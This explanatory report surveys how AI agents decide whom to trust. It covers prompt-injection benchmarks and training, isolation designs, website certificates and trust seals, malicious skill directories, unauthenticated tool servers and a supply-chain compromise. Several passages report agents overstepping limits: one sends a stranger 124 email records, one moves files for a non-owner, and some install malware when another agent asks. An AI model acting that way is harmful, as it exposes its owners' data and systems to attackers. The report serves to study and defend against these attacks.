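For example, a developer requires answers in English, and a user asks for a summary of a web page in under 50 words. The developer's instruction limits the model to English responses, and the user's request narrows these to short ones. If the web page contains an instruction to answer in French, the model ignores it because none of the remaining responses would satisfy it.

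Taken literally, the formula has a gap. If the page instead tells the model to add a link to a shop, the model would obey, because a short English summary can include a link. It could also obey an instruction to forward the user's emails if no higher source had forbidden it. OpenAI's chain of command closes this gap in principle by giving web pages no authority, even when their instructions don't conflict with anything.

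### How well the training works

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow the ranking. Each exercise had a simple instruction from a high-ranked source, such as "never reveal this PIN", and a short program that checked whether the response obeyed it. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, then revised the message based on the result. The training rewarded GPT-5-Mini when it still obeyed the original instruction. Some exercises contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not succeed by refusing everything.

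Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that followed the higher-ranked source rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. The training made the model slightly worse on two other measures. Its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and its score for the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed.

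If 88.2% of human attacks fail, about one in eight still succeeds. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.882¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but a determined attacker can usually try again.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested a wider range of models in *IH-Benchmark*. They ran 2,323 conflicts between instructions five times on each of 32 model configurations. In some conflicts, a user asked the model to break a rule in its system instructions. In the others, text returned by a tool told the model to do something the user had not asked for. Some of these took place in simulations of a coding assistant, a shop and a health support service, where the model chose its own actions and their effects lasted until the end of the test.

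The averages give equal weight to each category of rule. Both models from *Agents of Chaos* were included.

| Share of tests in which the model followed the higher-ranked source | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions against a user's message | 93.1% | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| User's request against text from a tool | 100% | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| – with no warning about such text | 100% | 56.0% | 63.4% |
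| – with a detailed warning | 100% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| – when the text tries to obtain private information | 100% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| – when the text tries to change the answer's language or format | 100% | 31.6% | 49.8% |

Models were better at resisting instructions to take dangerous actions than instructions to change the content of an answer. On average, they resisted 94.0% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a document said. An agent might therefore keep its owner's files safe but still give the owner a false summary.

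A model passed if it ignored the injected instruction, sometimes even without finishing the user's task, so the scores do not measure how useful a model remained under attack. The injected texts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt them after each failure.

The scores do not match what happened on Discord. Kimi resisted 92.5% of the attempts to obtain private information, yet Ash, which used Kimi, sent a stranger 124 email records. Claude scored 100% against text from tools, yet Mira moved files for someone who was not its owner. The benchmark gives a model one message from one user, followed by text from a tool. Ash had a long conversation with a person who pressured it, and its instructions did not clearly define what that person could request. A model can be very good at ignoring orders in documents and still need a way to determine which of several people to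 obey.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the chain of command. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answer in training for a reason that fails elsewhere. Researchers are still looking for better training exercises. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), from October, describes training a model on pairs of text-processing instructions. A short program carries out each instruction, and the model learns to choose between the two resulting responses.

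### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

A developer can also design the system so that a deceived model can do little harm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, distinguishes information that influences a decision from a source with authority to make one. A company directory can supply a colleague's address, for example, but cannot give an agent permission to send her a confidential report.

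One design uses two models. If an owner asks an agent to summarise the day's emails and send him the result, such a system could work as follows.

1. The first model sees only the owner's request. It writes a plan: fetch today's emails, summarise them and send the summary to the owner's address.
2. The second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
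3. The software labels the summary as untrusted and inserts it into the message without showing it to the first model.
4. Before sending the message, the software checks that the recipient's address came from the owner and not from an email.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it but has no means of doing so, because the plan and the recipient are already fixed. The email could still make the summary false, because the summary the owner asked for depends on the emails' contents.

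Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that check actions at other points. Progent compares each proposed tool call with a policy and requires approval before expanding the policy. ToolFence checks where sensitive details in a call came from. These checks are unreliable if the information they use is wrong. If the software had labelled Ash's rulebook as trusted because it was linked from the agent's memory, the attacker's changes would have been trusted too.

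Under strict separation, the agent loses the freedom to act on what it reads. Summarising emails needs little of that freedom, but an instruction such as "sort out whatever my landlord is asking for" needs a lot, because the agent cannot plan the work before it opens the email. The owner could approve each action that an email suggests, but if 40 emails a day led to ten such actions, he might start approving them without reading them. Zhou and Zhang describe the difficulty as giving an agent enough authority to explore while limiting what it can do with what it finds. One system in their survey, Prudentia, tries to choose plans that need fewer approvals.

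Separation may also do little about the failures that Jha and colleagues studied. They point out that researchers designed these defences against attackers, so it is unclear how much the defences help when an agent oversteps its task because of an ordinary error.

### Whether agents trust other agents too much

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, so an instruction may come from software that has been deceived. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents based on 18 models install malicious software, and compared how they responded when the same request came from different sources.

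| Where the request came from | Models that carried it out |
|---|---|
| A user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The totals alone are weak evidence that models place special trust in agents, since only one more model obeyed another agent than obeyed a user. They also don't show how often each model failed, because they count models rather than attempts. Better evidence comes from the models that refused the request from a user or a document but carried it out when another agent passed it on.

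The set-up could explain part of this. Only the first agent dealt with the user and outside documents, and the second received all its work from the first. Obeying the first agent was the second agent's normal job, though it should have refused to install malicious software. The experiment does not show that an agent would trust a stranger's agent as readily. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier.

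Agents can give too much weight to other agents' opinions as well as their orders. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models often adopted other agents' answers even when these were wrong or contradicted what the models already knew. The models also made poor use of the other agents' track records, relying more on superficial cues in the current conversation. The paper proposes that a model assess how reliable each agent has been before combining their answers. Such track records require lasting identities, because an unreliable agent could otherwise return under a new name.

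An agent that distrusted all others would miss useful warnings. When Doug learned that Mira had moved a file for the researcher whose request Doug had refused, it warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira said it would stop fulfilling her file requests. But agents can also pass on false accusations. After Ash wrote on Moltbook about the secret it had tried to delete, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although the password was fictional and its author had asked Ash to delete it. An agent that receives a warning can check the facts or ask its owner without letting the sender decide what it does next.

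## Website certificates and trust seals: what a certifier can and cannot vouch for

An AI agent usually checks a fact or books a room on somebody else's website. Like a browser, the agent's software relies on the site's *certificate*, a signed statement that links a domain name to a public key. Companies have sold certificates since the 1990s, and others have sold seals meant to show that a site treats its visitors well. Both have a long record of successes and failures.

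### How a browser checks a site

A *certificate authority* is an organisation that issues certificates. The makers of browsers and operating systems choose which authorities to accept and include those authorities' public keys, known as *roots*, in their software. An authority usually uses its root key to certify *intermediate* keys, and uses those to sign the certificates of individual websites. When a guest opens the Harbour Hotel's website, the browser checks its certificate as follows.

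1. The hotel's server sends its own certificate and the intermediate's certificate.
2. The browser checks that the hotel's certificate is in date and names the domain the guest asked for.
3. The browser uses the intermediate's public key to check the signature on the hotel's certificate, and the root key to check the signature on the intermediate's.
4. The server signs part of the opening exchange, which proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate.

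Most websites have a *domain-validated* certificate. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) explains that a site's owner gets one by proving control of the domain. Typically the certificate authority sends the applicant a random value and checks that it appears at an agreed place on the site. The check takes seconds and has a clear result, but it does not show who the owner is or whether a hotel advertised on the site exists. A fraudster who registers a similar domain name can get a valid certificate for it.

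Attackers can also take control of a domain. In October 2026, *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers had hijacked three country-code domains, the endings countries use for their web addresses.

### DigiNotar

A certificate authority can technically issue a certificate for any domain, so a break-in at one authority endangers websites that have never dealt with it. This happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final report on the investigation by the security company Fox-IT. Some details below come from Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011).

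| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software |
| 1 July | The intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issued the first false certificates, including one for google.com |
| 19–27 July | DigiNotar found and revoked 332 false certificates, and thought it had contained the break-in |
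| 4 August | Use of the Google certificate began to rise quickly |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from his browser on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not yet done so followed |
| 20 September | A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt |

The attackers probably planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into numerical addresses. People who tried to visit Google then reached the attackers' computer, which presented the false certificate, and most browsers accepted it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several can share an address. The forum user got a warning because Chrome made an extra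 check on certificates for Google's sites.

DigiNotar missed the Google certificate in July because the certificate's serial number was not in the company's records. Browsers that checked the certificate with DigiNotar did not detect the problem either, because DigiNotar's server was designed to return "good" for any certificate it had no record of revoking. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate it did not recognise.

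Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had administrator rights on the certificate servers, which also stored the logs, and someone had tampered with them. Some false certificates might also have been almost indistinguishable from real ones. So nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, even one issued to an honest customer.

*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not promptly telling customers or the government about the break-in. DigiNotar formally reported it to the police on 5 September, nearly seven weeks after finding the first false certificates.

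### Public certificate logs

In July 2011, only DigiNotar could have noticed that it had issued a certificate for google.com. *Certificate Transparency*, a system Google's engineers developed after such failures, lets anyone see which certificates authorities issue. The authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without these timestamps. Each log's operator also publishes a fingerprint computed from all the entries, so outsiders can detect an attempt to remove one.

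Today, an intruder at an authority would have to either leave a false certificate out of the logs, in which case browsers would reject it, or log it where Google can find it. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing the certificate, and they help the Harbour Hotel only if someone checks them for its name. Adoption was also slow, and Feisty Duck, a security publisher, reports that Firefox did not begin enforcing the system on desktop computers until version 135.

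The logs proved useful in October 2026, when a researcher called Wayne showed that he had the private keys of eight intermediates belonging to the authority eMudhra. eMudhra had generated the keys incorrectly, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a page set up to explain the incident. A proper key of this type is a number with about 116 digits. eMudhra's included 4, 56 and 237, according to press reports quoted in Tsai's (2026) blog post, also titled *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*. Anyone could have found the keys by trying the numbers up to 255, and then impersonated any website.

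The keys had been in this state since April 2025. The logs held no certificates from these intermediates, which indicates that nobody could have used the keys against browsers that enforce logging. Firefox and Chrome blocked the intermediates on 17 October, the day Wayne reported them.

Many other programs do not check the logs. Apple's notice, also quoted by Tsai, warns that Mac command-line tools such as curl and Python may ignore both Apple's block and revocation. AI agents often fetch web pages with tools like these, so an agent may be less protected than its owner's browser on the same computer.

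### Expiry and revocation

A certificate records what an authority checked on a particular day. If the hotel sells its domain, it may still hold a valid certificate for that domain and the private key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives this as one reason for shortening certificate lifetimes. The ballot passed with votes from twenty-five authorities and all four browser makers, while five authorities abstained.

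According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, the maximum lifetime of a website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Authorities will eventually have to recheck control of a domain if their last check is more than ten days old.

In some cases authorities must revoke a certificate within 24 hours. Telling browsers that a certificate has been revoked is harder. For years, many browsers checked each certificate with the authority when they loaded a site. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that this slowed browsing and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. If the browser got no response, it usually accepted the certificate, so an attacker could block the check and keep using a revoked certificate. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, was answering about 340 billion of these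 requests a month in early 2025. It scheduled the end of this service for August 2025 and now relies on published lists of revoked certificates.

Browser makers condense these lists and send them to users. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that Firefox updates its list every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day, and that the list covers every revoked certificate in the public logs. Chrome's list contained about 35,000 of four million revocations. Google chooses which to include, but Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones, because about half of revocations have no stated reason.

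APNIC doubts that shorter certificate lifetimes help much, because an attacker can do damage within minutes and a stolen key may still work for weeks. Shorter lifetimes should help more with slower problems, such as a sold domain or an unnoticed key theft. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* (2025) describes certificates that expire so soon that they need no revocation information.

Strict enforcement can also disrupt websites. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, reports that 403,643 certificates lost their validity in October because of an error in the documentation of GoDaddy, another authority. Browsers warned visitors away from sites, including some run by governments, although no attacker was involved.

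### Checking the company behind the domain

For an *extended validation* certificate, the authority also checks which legally registered company owns the site. This takes days or weeks and costs more. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address so that customers might notice if it was missing from a copy of their bank's site.

Thompson and colleagues at Google tested whether people used the name. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid it from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser. If people relied on the name, those who could not see it should have been less willing to fill in forms or enter card details.

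| On sites with extended validation | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved-card suggestions accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits in which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. Clicking on the name opened the panel, so some of those clicks may have been accidents. The researchers also made 60 comparisons on the 20 most visited sites. One difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On one site, people who could not see the name visited about four fewer pages.

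Because the experiment used genuine websites, it could not measure whether people already suspicious of a strange address would look for the name. But a survey by the same team also found that people paid little attention to the name. The researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company's name. No more than 8% of any group remarked on the code.

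The name could also mislead people who did read it. Companies in two countries can register the same name, and the budgeting site mint.com showed the name of its owner, Intuit. Even when the name is correct, extended validation is not meant to establish that the company is honest or safe.

Chrome and Firefox moved the company's name out of the address bar later in 2019. The certificates still exist, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) aligned the wording of their rules with the general limits on certificate lifetimes. An AI agent could make better use of them than people did, since its software can compare the company's name with the expected one on every visit. But the agent would have to know which name to expect. If it were looking for a company called Mint, it would have rejected the real site because the certificate showed a different name.

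### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

Trust seals are a more ambitious kind of certification because they concern a site's conduct. One of the best known came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal.

Edelman studied about half a million of the most visited websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

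| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely as sites without it to be untrustworthy, as judged by SiteAdvisor's tests. Complicated sites might be more likely to have a seal and also have more ways to fail the tests, so he repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads. The gap was smaller but still significant.

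BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did better. But only three of them were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. Among the sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of BBBOnLine's seal was negative and more than twice the size of TRUSTe's, though not statistically significant.

Edelman attributed TRUSTe's result to *adverse selection*, in which the sites that least deserve a certificate want it most. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already know. Visitors who are slow to learn what a seal is worth may keep trusting it because of its early, respectable members. Using archived membership lists, he found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were in January 2006. This assumes that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor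 tested it.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study. It said 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and all the others had to make changes before they received it. It considered SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and said SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe also discussed four members that Edelman had criticised by name. It said two had left the programme, a third had been on its list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

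TRUSTe was right that SiteAdvisor tested for something other than what the seal certified. TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how many emails a site could send, so a site could bombard people with messages and still comply. The study is therefore better evidence about whether visitors could take the seal as a sign of a safe site than about whether members kept their promises. SiteAdvisor's errors could explain the gap only if it misjudged sites with the seal more often than other sites.

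The two sides also disagreed about enforcement. Edelman reported that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of a company that New York's attorney general later sued.

### How a seal can become a warning

A certifier can reject half of the bad applicants and still issue a misleading seal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 websites are bad. Good sites have little need for a seal, so only 10% of them apply, compared with 40% of bad sites. The certifier gets 95 good applicants and 20 bad ones. If it passes all the good ones and half of the bad ones, 10 of the 105 certified sites are bad (9.5%), compared with 40 of the other 895 (4.5%).

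Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal is evidence that a site is good only if good sites are more likely than bad sites to have one. In this example, 10% of good sites have the seal. 40% of bad sites apply and half of those are accepted, so 20% of bad sites have it. If the same sites apply, the certifier must reject more than three-quarters of the bad applicants for the seal to be evidence that a site is good.

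| | Bad sites among the certified | Bad sites among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 of 105 (9.5%) | 40 of 895 (4.5%) |
| Certifier rejects 90% of bad applicants | 2 of 97 (2.1%) | 48 of 903 (5.3%) |
| It does so, and only 20% of bad sites apply | 1 of 96 (1.0%) | 49 of 904 (5.4%) |
| Every site must apply, with the original checks | 25 of 975 (2.6%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

The certifier may have no financial reason to reject more bad sites. Suppose it earns 1,000 euros per certificate, and stricter checks cost 200 euros for each of the 115 applicants. The checks would cost 23,000 euros, and turning away eight more bad sites would lose 8,000 euros in fees. If the certifier had to pay more than 3,875 euros (31,000 / 8) in compensation for each bad site it passed, the stricter checks would be worthwhile. Bad sites might then apply less often, as in the third row, because they would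 be less likely to pass.

Edelman suggested making certifiers liable when they are negligent. TRUSTe told users in its terms at the time not to rely on its certifications, so it risked little if one was wrong.

Compulsory certification removes adverse selection because good sites can no longer opt out. The checks in the last row are no better than the original ones, but a missing seal is now proof of a bad site, provided the certifier never fails a good one. If it wrongly failed 2% of good sites, 19 honest businesses would lack a seal along with the 25 bad ones, and customers would avoid them all.

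### Could a certificate vouch for an agent?

These cases suggest that an informative certificate needs a standard that someone can test, a certifier with something to lose, prompt revocation and public records. Domain certificates now meet these conditions fairly well, partly because of changes made after the DigiNotar breach. An AI agent is harder to certify because its behaviour varies with what it reads.

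A certificate authority can confirm control of a domain with a single test, but no single test can show that an agent resists prompt injection. If an agent resists all 300 attacks that a laboratory tries, the laboratory can be fairly confident that the agent's failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of resisting them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). But even an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would fail about five times a day if it met 1,000 such attacks daily. The estimate also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

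A laboratory can be more certain about limits that ordinary software imposes on the agent. If the payment system rejects any payment over 300 euros, the limit holds no matter what the agent reads. Like domain validation, a certificate for that limit would establish one useful fact, but it would not show whether the agent chooses a good hotel.

DigiNotar lost its business because browser makers removed it from their lists of trusted certifiers. Card networks or large websites could likewise stop accepting certificates from a laboratory that tests AI agents carelessly, but its mistakes would be harder to prove. A google.com certificate that Google never requested is plainly false. If a certified agent leaks an email, however, the laboratory can say that it never promised a failure rate of zero, or that the operator has since changed the agent's instructions. To hold the laboratory responsible,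 others would need its published failure rate and a reliable record of the version it tested.

Revoking agents' certificates would be difficult because many agents share the same few models, so a newly discovered attack might work on thousands of certified agents at once. Revoking all their certificates would interrupt thousands of businesses, so the certifier would be under pressure to wait. The CA/Browser Forum admits that certificate authorities do not consistently revoke website certificates on time.

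Short certificate lifetimes would avoid that decision, but testing an agent costs more than checking a domain. If each of the 300 attacks cost one euro to run, renewing the certificate every 47 days would cost about 2,300 euros a year. A new model or tool would require another test between renewals.

Public logs expose false website certificates because a domain's owner can recognize certificates it didn't request. Nobody has similar knowledge to check a log entry stating that an agent passed a safety test. The certifier would also have to publish its methods, the failures it found and how it handled complaints. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), a public incident record that was still open on 10 November, for example, lets outsiders follow a certifier's response to its own mistake.

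For agents, some of this information would be risky to publish. Complaints may contain private conversations, and developers could train their agents to pass a published set of attacks without making them safer against others. A laboratory could keep its current attacks secret and publish them after replacing them. Outsiders could then check its work, but only after people had relied on the certificates.

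## Skill directories and source labels: what agents install and believe

An agent can learn from a website's certificate which domain it has reached, but it needs other evidence to decide whether to install a tool it finds there or believe what it reads. OpenClaw agents, for example, can install *skills* from ClawHub, a public directory. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a task such as summarising videos. An agent follows the instructions with its own access to files, email and passwords, so a harmful skill can misuse all of them.

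### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026 anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old could publish a skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills then in the directory, classified 341 (12%) as malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. By 16 February the directory had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824 (about 8%). Koi sells software for vetting such add-ons, so it benefits from the alarm, but OpenClaw also says that attackers targeted the directory from the start.

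Most of the harmful skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers. Users following their instructions first had to install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Twenty-nine had names easy to confuse with ClawHub's own. Two others worked as advertised but secretly gave an attacker control of the computer, and a supposed weather tool sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

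ClawHub soon let users report skills, and hid any skill that more than three users had reported. An attacker with four accounts could presumably hide a rival's skill by reporting it from each account, which would be a small Sybil attack.

In February, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. OpenClaw says ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal rates malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw also warned users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

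Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two delivered password-stealing software in much the same way as the first campaign, and ClawHub's checks had rated one of them "Pass". A third contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made it too large for many scanners to examine. Another company had exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

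The other two skills made money for their publishers without conventional malware. One recommended financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It downloaded the list of products from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations without changing the files that ClawHub scanned. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme to enrich its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. These examples prove that the checks missed some harmful skills, but not how many.

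### Scanners that disagree

ClawHub expanded its checks in June. An AI model now rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious, using the results of three scanners and the publisher's history. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) stresses that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a second looks for dangerous patterns in code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and for skills that do something other than their stated job.

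According to OpenClaw, the model rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Users may start ignoring the warnings when more than a third of the directory is rated suspicious. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three scanners. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills rated malicious, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the model's input included VirusTotal's result.

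Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers independently examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human attention, a broader category than malware.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flagged skills it caught | Share of its own flags the reviewers agreed with |
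|---|---|---|
| AI-based | 61% | 67% |
| Code patterns | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to a March archive, so they may not hold for the whole directory.

Combining the scanners does not solve the problem. Of the 61,990 skills that all three rated, at least one scanner flagged 24,148 (39%), while all three flagged only 446 (0.7%). ClawHub would lose many useful tools if it blocked every skill with at least one flag, but blocking only those with three would miss most of the skills that deserve attention.

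### Tool servers without a login

Agents also use tools that run on other people's computers. A server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sends the agent a list of its tools with a description of each, and the agent's model chooses which one to use. If the server doesn't require a login, anyone who finds it may be able to use its tools.

The security company Knostic found 1,862 such servers but manually checked only 119, or about 6%, according to its own report, Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*. All 119 revealed their lists of tools without a login. Knostic did not try to use any tool, so some servers might have asked for a login at that point. It had also searched for servers that answered strangers, so its sample was unlikely to include protected ones. The widely repeated claim that all of these servers lacked authentication therefore goes beyond what Knostic tested. Gentyala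 (2026), for example, refers to 1,862 unauthenticated servers and credits Knostic. Knostic encouraged the misunderstanding by writing that all the servers it discovered were insecure.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 7,973 live servers. They found that 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the unprotected servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records.

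OAuth did not guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 servers that used it (a separate sample from Knostic's 119) and found at least one flaw in each. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may have been better protected.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July lacked OAuth, though some of those may have used fixed keys for authentication instead. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%.

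Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 exposed services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys only began scanning on 24 April, so part of the increase came from more complete scanning. It classed 687 of the 12,520 services as offering control of a computer, for example by running commands. Censys did not try the tools, and at least one server looked like a decoy meant to attract attackers.

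A login keeps strangers out of a server, but the server can still send false data or a prompt injection to an agent that logs in.

### What a signed description proves

Agents also publish descriptions of themselves. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, uses *agent cards*, files that list an agent's name, provider, abilities and web address. Suppose a traveller's agent finds a card that names the Harbour Hotel as the provider and lists handling refunds as an ability. Anyone could have written the card, so its contents are only a claim until someone signs it.

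A2A lets the provider sign its card. A valid signature from the hotel would show that the card is genuine, but not that the hotel's agent calculates refunds correctly. Xiong and Zhang likewise note that signed records of where software came from do not certify that it is safe.

A signed description can also go out of date. Padilla mentions "rug pull" attacks, in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has approved it. An agent that keeps a copy of the approved description can spot changes to the wording, but not a change to the code that leaves the description the same.

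Since June, each skill on ClawHub has come with a Skill Card that gives the publisher, the skill's abilities and the scan results. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information itself, so users rely on ClawHub's checks instead of the publisher's word. *ClawHub Security Signals* lists signing as a proposed step, so ClawHub had not yet adopted it.

### LiteLLM: harmful code under a real name

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets programs use AI models from many companies through one interface, and some agent tools depend on it. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the main public directory of Python software. In March 2026, attackers published harmful versions there under LiteLLM's real name.

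1. On 19 March attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software.
2. The compromised scanner exposed a token that allowed its holder to publish LiteLLM on PyPI.
3. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two harmful versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.
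4. The new versions searched users' computers for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.
5. An outside company, FutureSearch (2026), made the first report to PyPI, which then blocked the package.

PyPI accepted the files because the token was genuine. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, so comparing it with the package would have revealed the change.

Accounts of the exposure differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The download counts do not show how many victims there were, because automated systems may download the same package repeatedly.

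PyPI recommends publishing with short-lived tokens tied to a project's release system. This method also produces a signed statement of where each release came from. If LiteLLM had been using this method, careful users could have noticed that the harmful versions lacked the usual statement. But an attacker who controlled the release system could have obtained a valid statement.

Users could also have protected themselves by refusing any version less than, say, three days old, as PyPI suggests. This would have avoided both harmful releases, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them. Another defence is to specify the exact version in advance. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copy did this and was unaffected. But Willison reports that 88% of the 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM did not restrict its version enough to exclude the harmful releases.

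### How source names affect an agent's choices

An agent also has to decide which information to use, and a source's name can influence that decision even when the content stays the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on twelve models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model saw pairs of equivalent news stories, research papers or products under different source names and was asked to choose the better one. The test controlled for the order of the items, so a model that ignored the names should have chosen each source about half the time.

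Several models strongly favoured particular sources, though some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the shop BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Telling models to ignore the source mostly failed to remove their preferences.

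In a forced choice between equivalent items, even a slight preference can decide nearly every case, so these percentages do not show how much quality a model would give up to get a favoured source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) came closer to measuring that. Song, Park and colleagues gave twelve models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. The models searched the web and chose from up to ten results.

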